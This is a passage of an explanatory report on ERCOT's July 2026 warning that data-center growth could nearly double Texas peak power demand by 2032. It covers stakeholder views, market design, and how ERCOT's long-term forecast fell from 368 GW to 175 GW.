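# ERCOT's July 2026 warning that Texas power demand could double by 2032

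## What ERCOT told lawmakers, and how the Texas grid works

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the nonprofit that runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market for most of Texas. On 29 July 2026, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told a state Senate committee that demand on the grid could reach about 175 gigawatts (GW) by 2032, nearly twice the record set the week before. Most of the increase would come from data centers, which house the computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. Vegas also said that shortages would become more frequent if almost all new power supply kept coming from wind, solar and batteries.

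### The hearing of 29 July 2026

The Business and Commerce Committee, led by Senator Charles Schwertner, met that day to discuss the state of the grid and the effect of new very-high-voltage (765-kilovolt) transmission lines on landowners, according to the Texas Senate's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). The Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2026) names more than thirty speakers on the grid, including Vegas and Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), the state regulator that oversees ERCOT. Amazon Web Services, Google and the developer Compass Datacenters sent representatives, as did owners of gas plants, manufacturers and the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Many ranchers and residents came to speak for themselves.

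Vegas attributed the growth to a "massive influx" of data centers, a growing population, and other industrial projects (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, The Texas Tribune). Gleeson emphasized the growth unrelated to data centers and said that serving it would take "a balanced mix of resources".

At least 65 GW of the increase would come from large projects, almost all of them data centers, according to Webb (2026), *Texas power demand could double with data center surge*. In *ERCOT Update*, the slides Vegas brought to the hearing, Vegas (2026) counted 150 projects, together asking for 65 GW, whose existing studies made them eligible for the most secure treatment in "Batch Zero", ERCOT's one-time joint study of large customers that want to connect. Webb's figure probably refers to these projects, though neither source connects the two figures. The 65 GW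 is a small part of the roughly 474 GW of requests ERCOT was tracking in June 2026 from large loads, which in Texas means single sites asking for 75 megawatts (MW) or more. Data centers made up about 90% of those requests.

The warning about shortages was conditional. "Well over 90 percent" of the capacity now joining the grid is renewables and batteries, Vegas said in remarks that appear in ABC13 Houston's *Texas power leaders warn more demand is coming* (2026). If that continued while demand grew very fast, Texas would have "a lot more scarcity events". The grid had come through the July heat easily, with more than 20 GW to spare at peak demand, but Vegas expected that ease to be gone in two to three years, well before 2032. Webb wrote of a greater chance of "grid emergency events". Vegas's phrase was milder, since a scarcity event can pass without anyone losing power. The Tribune reported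 that officials at the hearing were confident that the grid would meet the demand.

The 175 GW figure was also not an official forecast. In April, ERCOT had forecast demand of about 368 GW in 2032. Regulators thought that number was almost certainly wrong, and ERCOT was revising it when Vegas spoke. In a monthly report dated 10 July, ERCOT (2026) had said the adjusted figure would not be known until mid-August, two weeks after his remarks.

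### What doubling in six years would mean

A peak of 175 GW would be about 84 GW above the record of 91.3 GW. The 65 GW of large projects would make up more than three quarters of that increase, leaving at most 19 GW for households, shops and everything else. Demand peaked at 57.6 GW in 2000, according to ERCOT's table of yearly records, so the last 34 GW of growth in peak demand took 26 years.

Peak demand would have to grow about 11.5% a year to rise from 91.3 GW to 175 GW in six years. It grew about 2.2% a year between the records set in August 2023 and July 2026. Large projects account for all but 19 GW of the projected increase. That remainder alone would require growth of a little over 3% a year, so reaching 175 GW would require ordinary demand to grow faster too.

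The 2.2% probably understates how fast demand is growing now. Peaks depend on the weather, and neither the 2024 peak nor the 2025 peak exceeded the 2023 one. The 2026 peak was nearly 9% above the 2025 peak. Weekly average demand, which is less affected by one hot afternoon, also rose. *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026) reports the federal Energy Information Administration's finding that demand averaged 74.5 GW in the week ending 22 August 2026, 10% above the highest week of summer 2025 and 6% above the previous record, set in 2023.

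Heat explains some of this, but *Another Record Bites the Dust*, an analysis by the grid-data company Grid Status, compared demand at similar temperatures and still found clear growth in several regions. In the small West region, it attributed the jump to one partly opened data center in Abilene, part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Growth has picked up, and data centers are already contributing to it, but one hot summer is weak evidence that demand will grow 11.5% a year until 2032.

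ERCOT's short-term forecasts have been fairly accurate. In June, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026), it expected summer demand to peak at around 92,200 MW, which was about 1% too high. That accuracy is little evidence that the 2032 forecast is reliable, because a summer forecast depends mostly on weather and on customers who are already connected.

### The demand records

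Peak demand is the highest rate of electricity use in a period. Planners care about it more than about the average, because the grid needs enough supply for its worst hour. The yearly peaks since 2022 run as follows, with the one-day record of 21 July 2026 added:

| Date | Peak demand (MW) | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2022 | 80,148 | Record until summer 2023 |
| 10 August 2023 | 85,508 | Record until July 2026 |
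| 20 August 2024 | 85,245 | First reported as a record, later settled below 2023 |
| 18 August 2025 | 83,679 | Below the record |
| 21 July 2026 | 87,403 | Record for one day |
| 22 July 2026 | 91,134 (preliminary) | Record as of early November 2026 |

The 2023 figure was the tenth record of that summer, according to Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site. Early readings need some care, as the 2024 entry shows. *ERCOT breaks all-time demand record Tuesday* (Terry, 2024) reported a new record of 85,931 MW, based on ERCOT's live tracker. A year later, ERCOT (2025) gave that day's peak as 85,245 MW, below the 2023 record.

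The July 2026 record has the same problem to a lesser degree, with three reported figures. The Tribune and Grid Status give 91,308 MW. ERCOT (2026), in its overview for July, gives 91,134 MW, a preliminary average for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. Several later accounts give 91,089 MW, which fits ERCOT's statement in the same overview that the new record exceeded the old one by 5,581 MW (91,134 MW does not). The 91,308 MW figure is probably a reading over a shorter interval, as in 2024. All three figures are within a quarter of one percent of each other, so the choice among them doesn't affect the argument about 2032.

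The record set on 22 July still stood on 2 November, according to IEEFA's *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*. (IEEFA, the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, is a research group that favors a move away from fossil fuels.) ERCOT had expected demand to pass that record every day from 20 to 24 August, as Rosenthal and Hast (2026) reported on 18 August in *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags*. Demand did top the old 2023 record on all but five days in August.

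Since December 2025, ERCOT has excluded the power that batteries draw while charging from its public demand figures. Grid Status calculated that with charging included, the system carried more load on 30 July than on 22 July. Batteries charge when power is cheap, so they used not to charge at peak demand. In July 2026, prices were low enough that some of them charged during the peak.

### Power, energy and net load

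Power is the rate at which electricity flows, measured in megawatts or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Energy is the amount that flows over time, measured in megawatt-hours. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours in a day. By the Tribune's rule of thumb, one megawatt is enough for about 250 Texas homes at peak hours.

Peak demand can be much higher than average demand. In July 2026 ERCOT's power plants produced 51,550 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 69 GW, while the peak was 91 GW. The gap is mostly due to air conditioning, which uses more power in the afternoon and less at night. A data center running around the clock raises demand at night as well as in the afternoon. A grid can therefore have plenty of power at 5 p.m. and too little at 9 p.m. on the same day.

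Engineers measure this with net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output at that moment. Other sources must supply the remainder. On 22 July 2026, demand peaked before 6 p.m., while the sun was still well up. Net load peaked around 8 p.m. at 75,733 MW, after solar output had faded and on a day with very little wind. That was also a record, beating the previous one by 7.3 GW, a wider margin than for the demand record. According to Grid Status, the previous net load record was set on the winter morning of 20 February 2025, when electric heaters were running before sunrise. Adding solar panels helps a lot with peak demand on a July afternoon but does almost nothing to meet a winter peak at dawn.

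Dispatchable plants, which operators can turn up on command, serve most of the net load. Texans disagree about what counts as dispatchable. When Senator Phil King, the committee's vice chair, asked whether half of new capacity should have to be dispatchable, he meant gas plants, according to Inside Climate News' *As Solar and Batteries Dominate in Texas*. IEEFA also counts batteries. Vegas's slides list batteries separately as "duration-limited", between "thermal dispatchable" plants and renewables. That seems the most useful classification, because a battery responds to a command as fast as any gas plant, but most of those in Texas can run at full output for only one or two hours before they are empty.

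### A separate grid and an energy-only market

The mainland United States has three main grids, in the East, the West and Texas. ERCOT runs the Texas grid, which covers about 90% of the state's electricity use and more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026). A handful of direct-current links to neighboring grids can together carry only about 1 GW, a little over 1% of the July peak. *ERCOT Update* (Rickerson, 2026), the slides of ERCOT's chief operating officer for the same hearing, describes ERCOT as the only body registered to plan the "Texas Interconnection". Because so little of its power crosses state lines, the grid is also exempt from most federal regulation of electricity markets. With so few links, ERCOT has to find nearly all of its supply within Texas during a shortage, while a grid in the Midwest can draw on several neighbors in a heat wave.

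Companies build and own the power plants, and ERCOT cannot order them to build more. They build when they expect a profit, so the way the market pays them matters a great deal. Texas has an energy-only market, which means generators earn money for delivering power and for holding reserves ready, but not just for owning a plant that could run. Several other American grids also pay generators for having capacity available, through capacity markets.

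Vegas told the senators that ERCOT calls on the cheapest power sources first. Wind and solar farms have no fuel to buy, so they supply as much as they can. Gas plants come next, then the state's 15 coal plants, until supply matches demand. The last and most expensive source needed largely determines prices, which are low when there is plenty of spare supply but can climb to a cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour when it runs short. A gas plant that sits idle through sunny afternoons has to earn much of its income in those few expensive hours.

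In such a market, high prices in scarce hours are meant to encourage companies to build new plants. But these prices arrive late, because they reflect today's supply and a new gas plant takes years to finish. On 20 August 2024 the real-time price reached the cap. On 22 July 2026, with demand about 6 GW higher, it never went above $378, largely because of new solar farms and batteries. That day's lower prices were good for customers but gave investors little reason to build anything for 2029.

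### From scarcity to rolling outages

A scarcity event is a period when spare electricity supply runs low and prices rise sharply. Several steps lie between a scarcity event and a blackout. Texas had a scarcity event in August 2024 without a blackout.

ERCOT's mildest alert is a Weather Watch, which it issues when it expects heat or cold, high demand and possibly thin reserves. Taylor Press' *ERCOT issues weather watch* told readers they didn't need to do anything because conditions should stay normal. Next, ERCOT asks people to voluntarily use less power, for example by turning up the thermostat. Texans heard these requests often in the summer of 2023. If reserves keep falling, ERCOT can declare an energy emergency, which has three levels. At the lower levels, it draws on outside help and on customers, many of them factories, that have agreed in advance to cut their use for payment. At the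 highest level, it can order local utilities to cut power to neighborhoods in turn. Supply and demand must match from second to second, and these rolling outages are meant to prevent a mismatch large enough to bring down the whole grid, which could take weeks to restart.

No supply shortage led ERCOT to take even the first of these steps in July 2026. Its overview of the month lists two notices, one about a solar storm's effect on the Earth's magnetic field and the other about a scheduling process that had failed to finish on time.

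Texas reached the last step in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. Days of freezing weather knocked out power plants and their gas supply just as demand for heating soared, and ERCOT ordered outages to save the grid. The outages were supposed to rotate, but for many people they did not, and millions were without power for days. More than 240 people died in Texas, according to E&E News' *Texas sharpens attacks on solar power*. ERCOT's review found that gas plants made up the largest share of the lost generation, though every kind of source had problems. The state's top Republicans blamed wind and solar in particular, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Legislature then passed laws that reorganized ERCOT's leadership and made generators protect their plants against extreme weather. Because of Uri, ERCOT's forecasts draw packed hearings, and senators associate "scarcity" with frozen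 houses, though the word also covers many evenings when the only consequence is an hour of high prices.

### Who makes the rules

ERCOT runs the grid from minute to minute, operates the market and plans the large transmission lines. It also drafts many of the technical rules, but the PUC has the final say on them. For instance, *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the commissioners were preparing in June 2026 to vote on ERCOT's proposal for a faster way to approve power for data centers. The PUC's members answer to the governor, who appoints them, and to the Legislature, which writes the statutes they apply.

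The Legislature meets in regular session only every other year, next in January 2027. In between, committees hold hearings like the one in July to decide what to take up. Gleeson and Vegas had appeared before Schwertner's committee earlier in 2026. According to E&E News' *Texas regulator grilled over data center costs*, members told them that constituents were calling every day about data centers. For the July hearing, the Senate had asked the committee to consider whether Texas needs further changes to support "a robust energy-only market", which could include anything from minor fixes to a new way of paying for gas plants.

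The main law on the subject so far is Senate Bill 6, which the Legislature passed in 2025. It applies chiefly to sites of 75 MW or more. It sets standards for connecting to the grid, with financial commitments meant to deter speculative requests, and reporting duties intended to make ERCOT's forecasts more believable. Large customers must cut their use or disconnect from the grid when power runs critically short. A data center that wants to set up beside an existing power plant faces a review, so that it does not take supply the rest of the grid needs in an emergency. The law also requires the PUC to reconsider how customers share the cost of transmission lines. Much of the law was still being turned into working rules when Vegas testified.

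By early September, Governor Greg Abbott had imposed a moratorium on new data center connections, and ERCOT was auditing the projects that had requested connections. The audit is due on 10 December 2026.

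## The main views of the warning

Almost everyone in the debate expects Texas to use much more electricity, though almost nobody defends the April forecast of 368 GW by 2032. ERCOT itself doubted the number the day it came out, when Vegas said in its news release, "We believe this forecast to be higher than expected future load growth" (ERCOT, 2026). People disagree about how much lower demand will be, what should supply the power, and who should lose money if Texas builds too much or too little.

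### ERCOT and the PUC: the growth is real and needs a mix of sources

Gleeson, the PUC's chair, publicly doubted the forecasts months before the hearing. "I don't think there's a lot of confidence in the numbers," he told an energy conference in March, according to Argus Media's *Texas power sector seeks 'real' load behind AI hype* (2026). Gleeson and Vegas still treat very fast growth as a fact to plan for. Their best argument is that demand would reach 175 GW with less than a fifth of the 474 GW that large customers had requested by June 2026. Senator Phil King said that no state, and probably no country, had ever had to absorb so much growth so quickly, as Webb reported.

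Both officials worry about the late evening, and both said that the riskiest hours now come much later in the day than they did five years ago. In practice, then, the "balanced mix" Gleeson asked for means more gas plants. Neither official blames solar panels or batteries. "We had no issue hitting that peak," Gleeson said of the July record, and The Texas Tribune reported that regulators expected more solar and storage to help meet future demand as well.

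For the warning to come true, data centers have to come online faster than plants that can run all night, and the mix of new supply has to stay roughly as it is. Vegas's "well over 90 percent" may overstate the share of renewables and batteries in that mix. They made up 86% of the 10.8 GW added between mid-October and mid-May, according to the *CEO Update* that Vegas (2026) gave ERCOT's board in June. Gas accounts for about 17% of the capacity in projects now applying to connect, according to the slides Vegas showed the senators, though many of those projects will never be built. The condition in the warning still looks likely to hold for the next few years.

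ERCOT has some reason to lean toward caution, because the public would blame it far more for a blackout than for an underused power line. Both agencies also want more authority over large customers, which they requested from lawmakers in July in their reply to a directive from the governor (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies respond to governor's data center directive*). But they rejected a forecast twice as high as 175 GW, which suggests they are not simply exaggerating demand.

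### Gas generators: plants will follow credible forecasts and better prices

Walt Baum runs Powering Texans, a trade association for companies that generate power from gas. Because Texas has an energy-only market, a company deciding whether to build has to believe that customers will exist and pay enough. A forecast full of data centers that may never open doesn't give it that confidence, and a bank can't lend on the basis of such a forecast. Baum told the senators that once ERCOT has reworked its forecast, "we're going to know these projects are real." He also raised the possibility of changing how ERCOT pays for dispatchable power.

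The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026), a conservative research group, objects to the direction of the whole grid, whereas Baum's complaint is about what investors can count on. The foundation credits the state with protecting gas and coal plants against severe weather since Winter Storm Uri, but argues that growing demand and greater reliance on wind and solar are offsetting those gains, resulting in "a widening deficit" of reliable capacity.

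NRG Energy, which owns power plants, has proposed an approach that relies less on ERCOT's forecast. In February, its executives told investors that "new large loads must bring their own power" and should sign contracts with the plants that supply them (NRG Energy, *Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026). In August, the company announced a 1.2 GW gas plant in Texas backed by a 15-year contract (Patel, *The POWER Interview*, 2026). A contract that long gives lenders the certainty that Baum wants from a better forecast and higher prices. If many data centers sign such contracts, the case for changing the whole market weakens.

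This argument assumes that a lack of money and confidence is holding back new gas plants. If the obstacle is instead a shortage of turbines, higher prices could make existing plants, including those owned by Baum's members, more profitable for years before many new ones were built. Baum may still be right about investment, but this is a reason to ask how soon new plants would arrive, especially since the state already offers low-interest loans to build them.

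### Solar and storage: the record so far

Cyrus Reed, conservation director of the Sierra Club's Texas chapter, responds to the warning by pointing to the grid's recent performance. Texas has met record summer demand since 2021, and Reed told the senators that solar and storage had made the grid "more reliable, less costly and cleaner". Three weeks later, in *Comments of the Lone Star Chapter of the Sierra Club*, Reed (2026) made the case more bluntly to a House committee: "Rather than a problem it is a solution." Reed says renewables supplied about 35% of the state's electricity in 2025, and more than half on many days.

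Vegas and Gleeson would accept nearly all of that. They disagree with Reed about whether the same sources can carry a much larger load through the night. Reed points out that batteries often steady the grid on winter mornings and summer evenings, the hours that worry ERCOT. The same disagreement has already arisen over the rules for the Dispatchable Reliability Reserve Service, a new kind of standby power that ERCOT plans to start paying for in 2028. Reed wants batteries to qualify for it. In March 2026 the PUC told ERCOT to consider batteries in a separate rule.

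Reed's side also thinks Texas has neglected the cheapest option, using less power. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* proposes raising utilities' energy-saving goals from about 0.2% of demand to 1% by 2030. It puts the possible savings at "thousands or even tens of thousands" of megawatts, but doesn't name the reports behind that very wide range. Savings of 10,000 MW would cancel more than half of the growth that households, shops and other ordinary customers contribute to the 175 GW figure, while savings of 2,000 MW would make little difference.

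Success in July 2026 does not show that Texas will have enough power on a windless night in 2032. For Reed to be right about supply, Texas would need batteries that last much longer than today's one or two hours, or far more batteries than it needs at any one moment, so that some could discharge after others ran out. Slower demand growth would make either easier. Reed called the April forecast "clearly not realistic" and considered, as an illustration rather than a forecast, what would follow if demand in 2032 were closer to 110 or 120 GW. Reed also wants the state to stop connecting large data centers until lawmakers have written more safeguards, and that pause would itself slow demand growth.

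### Less growth than forecast

Some of the strongest doubts about the number of data centers come from people who build them. Haynes Strader, chief development officer of Skybox Datacenters, told a House committee in April that there had been "a ton of speculation". Landowners with power lines running through their property and some knowledge of real estate were submitting requests that nobody had a good way to stop or check. Buchele (2026), in *Texas lawmakers held a hearing on data centers*, reported that Strader and others expected ERCOT's new rules to identify some of the weaker projects. Skybox would benefit, since speculative requests compete with its own for space on the grid. But Reed and several power companies also support the Batch Zero process, so developers are far from the only ones who want to separate serious projects from the rest.

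Other skeptics think the customers are real but doubt that enough power plants can be built in time. Partly for this reason, the market research firm Ascend Analytics expects demand to peak at 120 GW in 2030. *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* (Wilden, 2026) quotes Ascend's Brent Nelson on demand from data centers: "If it can't get met, it's not coming online." Ascend agrees with Baum that the energy-only market no longer offers income certain enough to finance dispatchable plants. It also blames a shortage of gas turbines, which better prices alone would not fix quickly.

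These two reasons for expecting less growth have different consequences. If most of the requests are speculative, much of the problem Vegas described will never appear. If a lack of power plants limits growth, the shortage is real, but data centers will wait for power while other customers keep theirs. Those customers are protected only if ERCOT and the utilities can keep a finished data center waiting until there is enough power for it. If they connect it anyway, Texas will face the scarcity Vegas warned about, at a lower level of demand than 175 GW.

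Some who expect less growth than ERCOT still expect demand to rise quickly. Jim Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, told investors in May that growth of "at least 5% to 6%" a year through 2030 was reasonable in ERCOT, according to Utility Dive. Burke acknowledged that this was below many official projections and said it reflected the pace of physical construction. His lower estimate deserves some weight because Vistra sells electricity and would profit from a boom. Ascend's estimate implies growth of about 7% a year from the July 2026 record, while a peak of 175 GW in 2032 would require 11.5% a year. Even 5% a year is more than twice the rate at which the record rose between 2023 and 2026.

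Ramanan Krishnamoorti, who leads energy and innovation work at the University of Houston, thinks demand could go higher than Vegas said. He told ABC13 Houston that a doubling matched the university's own predictions, and that demand "could as much as quadruple" within ten years.

### Developers and advocates of flexible demand: cut use or bring power

Texas could connect many data centers without building a power plant to match each one if the centers used less power when demand peaks or ran on their own generators. Supporters of this idea expect data centers to use a great deal of energy over a year, but argue that not all of it has to add to the peak.

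The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a strong critic of wind and solar, also takes this view. In August testimony to a House committee, it said that data centers could "flex their consumption in concert with the needs of the grid" (Texas Public Policy Foundation, 2026). AI companies can postpone some model training, which takes weeks or months, more easily than they can postpone answering users. The foundation put more weight on on-site generators, which can replace power from the grid or feed power back into it.

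ERCOT has begun to write this bargain into its rules. GridLab (2026), a group that gives technical advice on power grids, describes new arrangements for sites that let ERCOT control their consumption and for sites that bring their own generation and limit what they draw from the grid. Reed says such sites can move toward the front of the line for connection. An earlier connection may be worth more than a payment to a developer in a hurry. The Reason Foundation's *Texas can expand data centers without raising electricity costs* makes the free-market case that Texas should welcome data centers under the same rules as other businesses, have developers pay for the grid upgrades they need, and reward flexible demand.

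ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, said that some data centers and cryptocurrency miners voluntarily reduced their power use during a storm in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). A miner can switch off its machines when power costs more than the coins are worth, but an AI data center may have customers waiting.

The company that promises flexibility may not control the computers. When lawmakers asked why Skybox had not signed a federal pledge to cover the extra costs of data centers, Strader replied that as a landlord "we're beholden to what our tenants want to do". The same difficulty probably applies to cutting power, because the tenant usually decides what the computers do. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, the largest tenants in Texas, have all signed the pledge on costs. A comparable promise about cutting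 power would have to come from them.

Reed did not object to ERCOT's optional arrangement for on-site power but does not want the state to require it, fearing hundreds of small gas and diesel plants that pollute their neighborhoods and supply nobody else. *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) reports that a handful of the largest proposed projects would together emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A data center that wants its own gas turbine also has to buy it in the same tight market as everyone else, so on-site power does not avoid the shortage that Ascend describes.

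### Governor Abbott and local critics: prove it and pay for it

Governor Greg Abbott's position is mostly about cost. In June 2026 he ordered the PUC to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need, and promised to work with lawmakers so that data centers add to the state's power supply as well as to demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). "Residential ratepayers will not foot the bill for this industry's growth," he said six weeks later, in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). The August audit requires data centers to show that they are real and to report, among other things, how much of their own power they will supply.

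Local critics want some of the same things for other reasons. Reed told the House committee that residents worried about water, air pollution and power use "are not misinformed as some have claimed". Reed asked for public reporting of each site's water and electricity use, more county authority over drainage and building standards, and rules that start at 25 MW instead of 75 MW. Little of this depends on the forecast, because people living beside a very large data center have the same worries about their wells whether the state's peak in 2032 is 120 GW or 175 GW.

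Governor Abbott wants to encourage on-site power, which Reed distrusts. They also disagree about timing. Abbott pledged in June to pursue new laws in the regular session that begins in January 2027, while Reed called in August for a special session of the Legislature.

Hardly anyone argues openly that households should subsidize data centers. Patel (2026) reports in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara have committed to Abbott's standards. It is harder to decide what "paying their own way" covers. Abbott's promise works best if the PUC can separate the costs that data centers cause from everyone else's, which is easier for a power line to a single site than for a long line that serves many customers. Data centers can also push up the market price of power, which raises other customers' bills even if developers have paid for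 all the wires. Krishnamoorti told ABC13 that "the consumer is going to have to bear some of that cost."

### How the views compare

The table compares the six views on the five questions that have to be answered from the evidence. Some people appear in more than one row, and Reed appears in the most.

| View | How good is the forecast? | How many data centers will be built? | What will supply power after dark? | Will data centers cut their use? | Who should pay? |
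|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT and the PUC | April's was too high; a reworked one will be better | Enough to add at least 65 GW by 2032 | More gas, alongside batteries and wind | The law requires it in emergencies | Large users should carry more of the cost of the grid |
| Gas generators | Too unreliable to invest on until ERCOT fixes it | Enough to justify new plants, though Vistra expects slower growth than ERCOT | Gas plants, if prices or contracts reward them | Useful, but no substitute for plants | Data centers, through long contracts (NRG) |
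| Supporters of solar and storage | April's was unrealistic; new rules should help | Far fewer than have applied | Batteries and wind, with lower demand | They should, and households should also get paid for cuts | Data centers, in full |
| Those who expect less growth | Too high | Only those with real backing, or only as many as new plants can supply | Too few new plants to serve every applicant | Not central to this view | Not central, though Ascend thinks the market pays too little for new plants |
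| Developers and advocates of flexible demand | Speculative requests inflate it | The serious projects, once rules screen out the rest | Generators at the site, many burning gas | Yes, if they gain by it | Developers, for the upgrades they need |
| Governor Abbott and local critics | Unproven until the state has checked the projects | Only those that pass the audit | Abbott wants data centers to bring power; Reed opposes requiring it | The audit asks what each site will do to reduce its demand on the grid | Data centers, never households |

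## How ERCOT forecasts demand, and why its figures moved from 368 to 175 gigawatts

Between April and July 2026, ERCOT's figure for peak demand in 2032 fell from 368 GW to 175 GW. The Texas economy did not change much in those three months, so the drop almost certainly came from a change in which data centers ERCOT chose to count.

ERCOT uses its long-term load forecast, a projection of demand several years ahead, to plan transmission lines and study reliability. It first models the growth of the existing economy, then adds the large new customers that utilities say are coming. In April the model gave about 111 GW for 2032, and the new customers added about 256 GW. With the same 111 GW from the model, a total of 175 GW would include only about 64 GW from new customers.

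### The economic base forecast

ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) describes how ERCOT derives its economic base forecast from population, the economy and weather. ERCOT first projects the number of premises (homes, small businesses and industrial sites) in each of eight weather zones, using county figures for housing, population and employment from the data company Moody's. A second model then estimates hourly demand from the number of premises, the hour, the day of the week, the month and the temperature. This model also includes the square and cube of temperature, because one more degree raises demand far more at 100°F than at 70°F.

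ERCOT fitted candidate models to a random 60% of its hourly data from January 2019 to May 2024, compared them on another 30%, and checked the best ones on the remaining 10%. A model that passes can use the weather and the number of customers to estimate demand in hours it wasn't fitted to. The test is weak evidence of accuracy seven years ahead, because all the test hours came from the same period as the data used to fit the models.

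Nobody knows what the weather will be in 2032, so ERCOT runs the model with the actual weather of each year from 2008 to 2024. This gives 17 versions of every future summer, and the forecast peak is the average of their peaks. ERCOT's *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025* (Lamb and Morris, 2025) calls an average of this kind the "50/50 forecast", because the weather should push the real peak above it in about half of all years.

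ERCOT then makes several smaller adjustments. In the 2025 forecast, electric vehicle charging added at most 474 MW in 2025 and 2,641 MW in 2031. Rooftop solar reduced the demand that the grid has to serve by up to 6,049 MW in 2031, but by only 2,410 MW at the summer peak, when it roughly offset the vehicle charging. ERCOT gave cryptocurrency miners, with about 3,700 MW on the system, their own daily pattern. Based on their past behavior, it assumed that in summer they would drop to half their usual demand when total demand on the grid peaked, and to 15% when net load peaked.

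Lamb and Morris put the base growth rate at only 1.1% to 1.3% a year. The 2026 base forecast grows faster, from 98.1 GW in 2026 to 111.3 GW in 2032, according to the slides Vegas gave ERCOT's board in April. That is about 2.1% a year, close to the rate at which the demand record has risen since 2023. The 2026 base also includes large sites already in operation and the growth of existing crypto mines.

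The forecast started too high, however. The actual peak in July 2026 was 91.3 GW, nearly 7 GW below the base forecast for that year. Utility Dive reported in April that ERCOT was separately projecting a summer peak between 90.5 and 98 GW, so the long-term forecast began at the top of ERCOT's own range.

Price response is another source of error, because some large users cut back during the summer peaks that determine their transmission charges. Hanson, Lackey and Warnken (2026) reported in *July 2026 Update to WMS*, slides from an ERCOT working group on power supply, that the base would be 3.1 to 3.3 GW higher without that response. ERCOT (2024) listed weather, the economy, energy efficiency, price response and large industrial customers as the main sources of uncertainty. Errors of a few gigawatts in the base are small compared with the error that large customers have since introduced.

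### How less certain projects entered the count

Developers of large sites apply to the utilities that own the transmission lines, and ERCOT asks those utilities what they expect to connect. For the 2025 forecast, ERCOT sorted the projects they reported into contracts and officer letters. Contract projects had a signed agreement with money committed. Officer-letter projects had no signed agreement, but a utility executive had vouched for them in a letter to an ERCOT executive.

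ERCOT counted only contracts until the Legislature passed House Bill 5066 in 2023. Lamb and Morris told a planning meeting that the law's most important effect was that ERCOT "must accept" officer letters as reasonable, though it had little data to check them against.

Planners count projects early because the lines would be late if they waited for every developer to sign. ERCOT noted in its June 2026 overview that developers can now build large sites, some of which use as much power as the state's biggest cities, faster than it can study and approve the lines to serve them. But the law let utilities judge which projects to count, and utilities earn a regulated return on the lines they build and lose little if a project they vouched for never opens.

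Senate Bill 6 then led the PUC to write a new forecasting rule, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Vegas told senators that spring that, from 2027, ERCOT would count only large loads that have signed an interconnection agreement under the new state standards. The PUC's proposed standards would require control of the site, financial security and a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. For 2026 only, the rule allowed different criteria, which appear to have been much looser, judging by the April 2026 forecast ERCOT made under them.

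### The 2025 forecast: 218 GW cut to about 150 GW

ERCOT had already included projects backed by officer letters in its 2024 forecast. The next forecast, from April 2025, put peak demand at 218 GW in 2031, assuming every project opened at the size and on the date the utilities gave. ERCOT published this figure but did not want to use it for planning, so it also produced an adjusted forecast based on how earlier projects had turned out.

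ERCOT cut the forecast in three ways. It assumed that all the new large projects would start 180 days late, the average delay among projects due to start between 2022 and 2024. It reduced the demand from data centers, apart from crypto mines, to 49.8% of the power they had requested, the average share that data centers due in those years had used at their peak. Finally, it reduced all demand in officer letters to 55.4%, the share of such projects due in 2024 that had started to draw power.

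The last two percentages are realization rates, meaning the share of requested demand that actually connects and draws power. ERCOT multiplies them together. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) gives the example of a 100 MW data center known only from an officer letter, which ERCOT counted as 100 × 55.4% × 49.8%, or 27.6 MW.

These rates came from real projects, but the evidence was limited. The officer-letter rate was based on one year of projects. A site that was only a few months late counted as a failure, and ERCOT's 180-day delay then adjusted for lateness a second time. The 49.8% figure included sites that had just opened and might use more power later. It also came from data centers planned before the rush to build for artificial intelligence. The owners of AI data centers may use more of the power they request, or they may have requested far more than they need. ERCOT's cuts could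 therefore be too large or too small.

For transmission planning, ERCOT made smaller cuts. Haesler's slides describe a version that counted all contracts in full and dropped the delay, but kept both percentages for officer letters. In that version, demand reached 150 to 156 GW in 2031.

ERCOT still needed permission to depart from the utilities' figures. The PUC at first declined to let ERCOT leave out certain projects without agreements until it had refined its method, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT, PUC Refining Future Load Projections*. On 5 June 2025 the commissioners approved a one-year exception, after a tense exchange reported by S&P Global (2025). Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman told Kristi Hobbs, ERCOT's vice president for system planning, that a chart was not enough. Hjaltman said "I don't know what math ERCOT is working with," having applied the percentages to ERCOT's numbers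 and found that the results did not match.

Hjaltman had a point. ERCOT applied different cuts to different groups of projects, so neither percentage alone would turn 218 GW into 150 GW. ERCOT also defined the 55.4% in two ways. In the April report it was the share of projects that had started, while in Haesler's slides it was the share of the projects' load in service. The two shares can differ greatly if the largest projects are the ones that fail. Hjaltman voted for the exception anyway, partly because it would last only a year and the Legislature had just passed Senate Bill 6.

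### The April 2026 forecast of 368 GW

On 15 April 2026, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast under the new rule of 278 GW for 2029 and 367.8 GW for 2032. These numbers were no more believable than the earlier ones. The figures below come from Vegas's slides for the board, and the middle column is calculated by subtraction.

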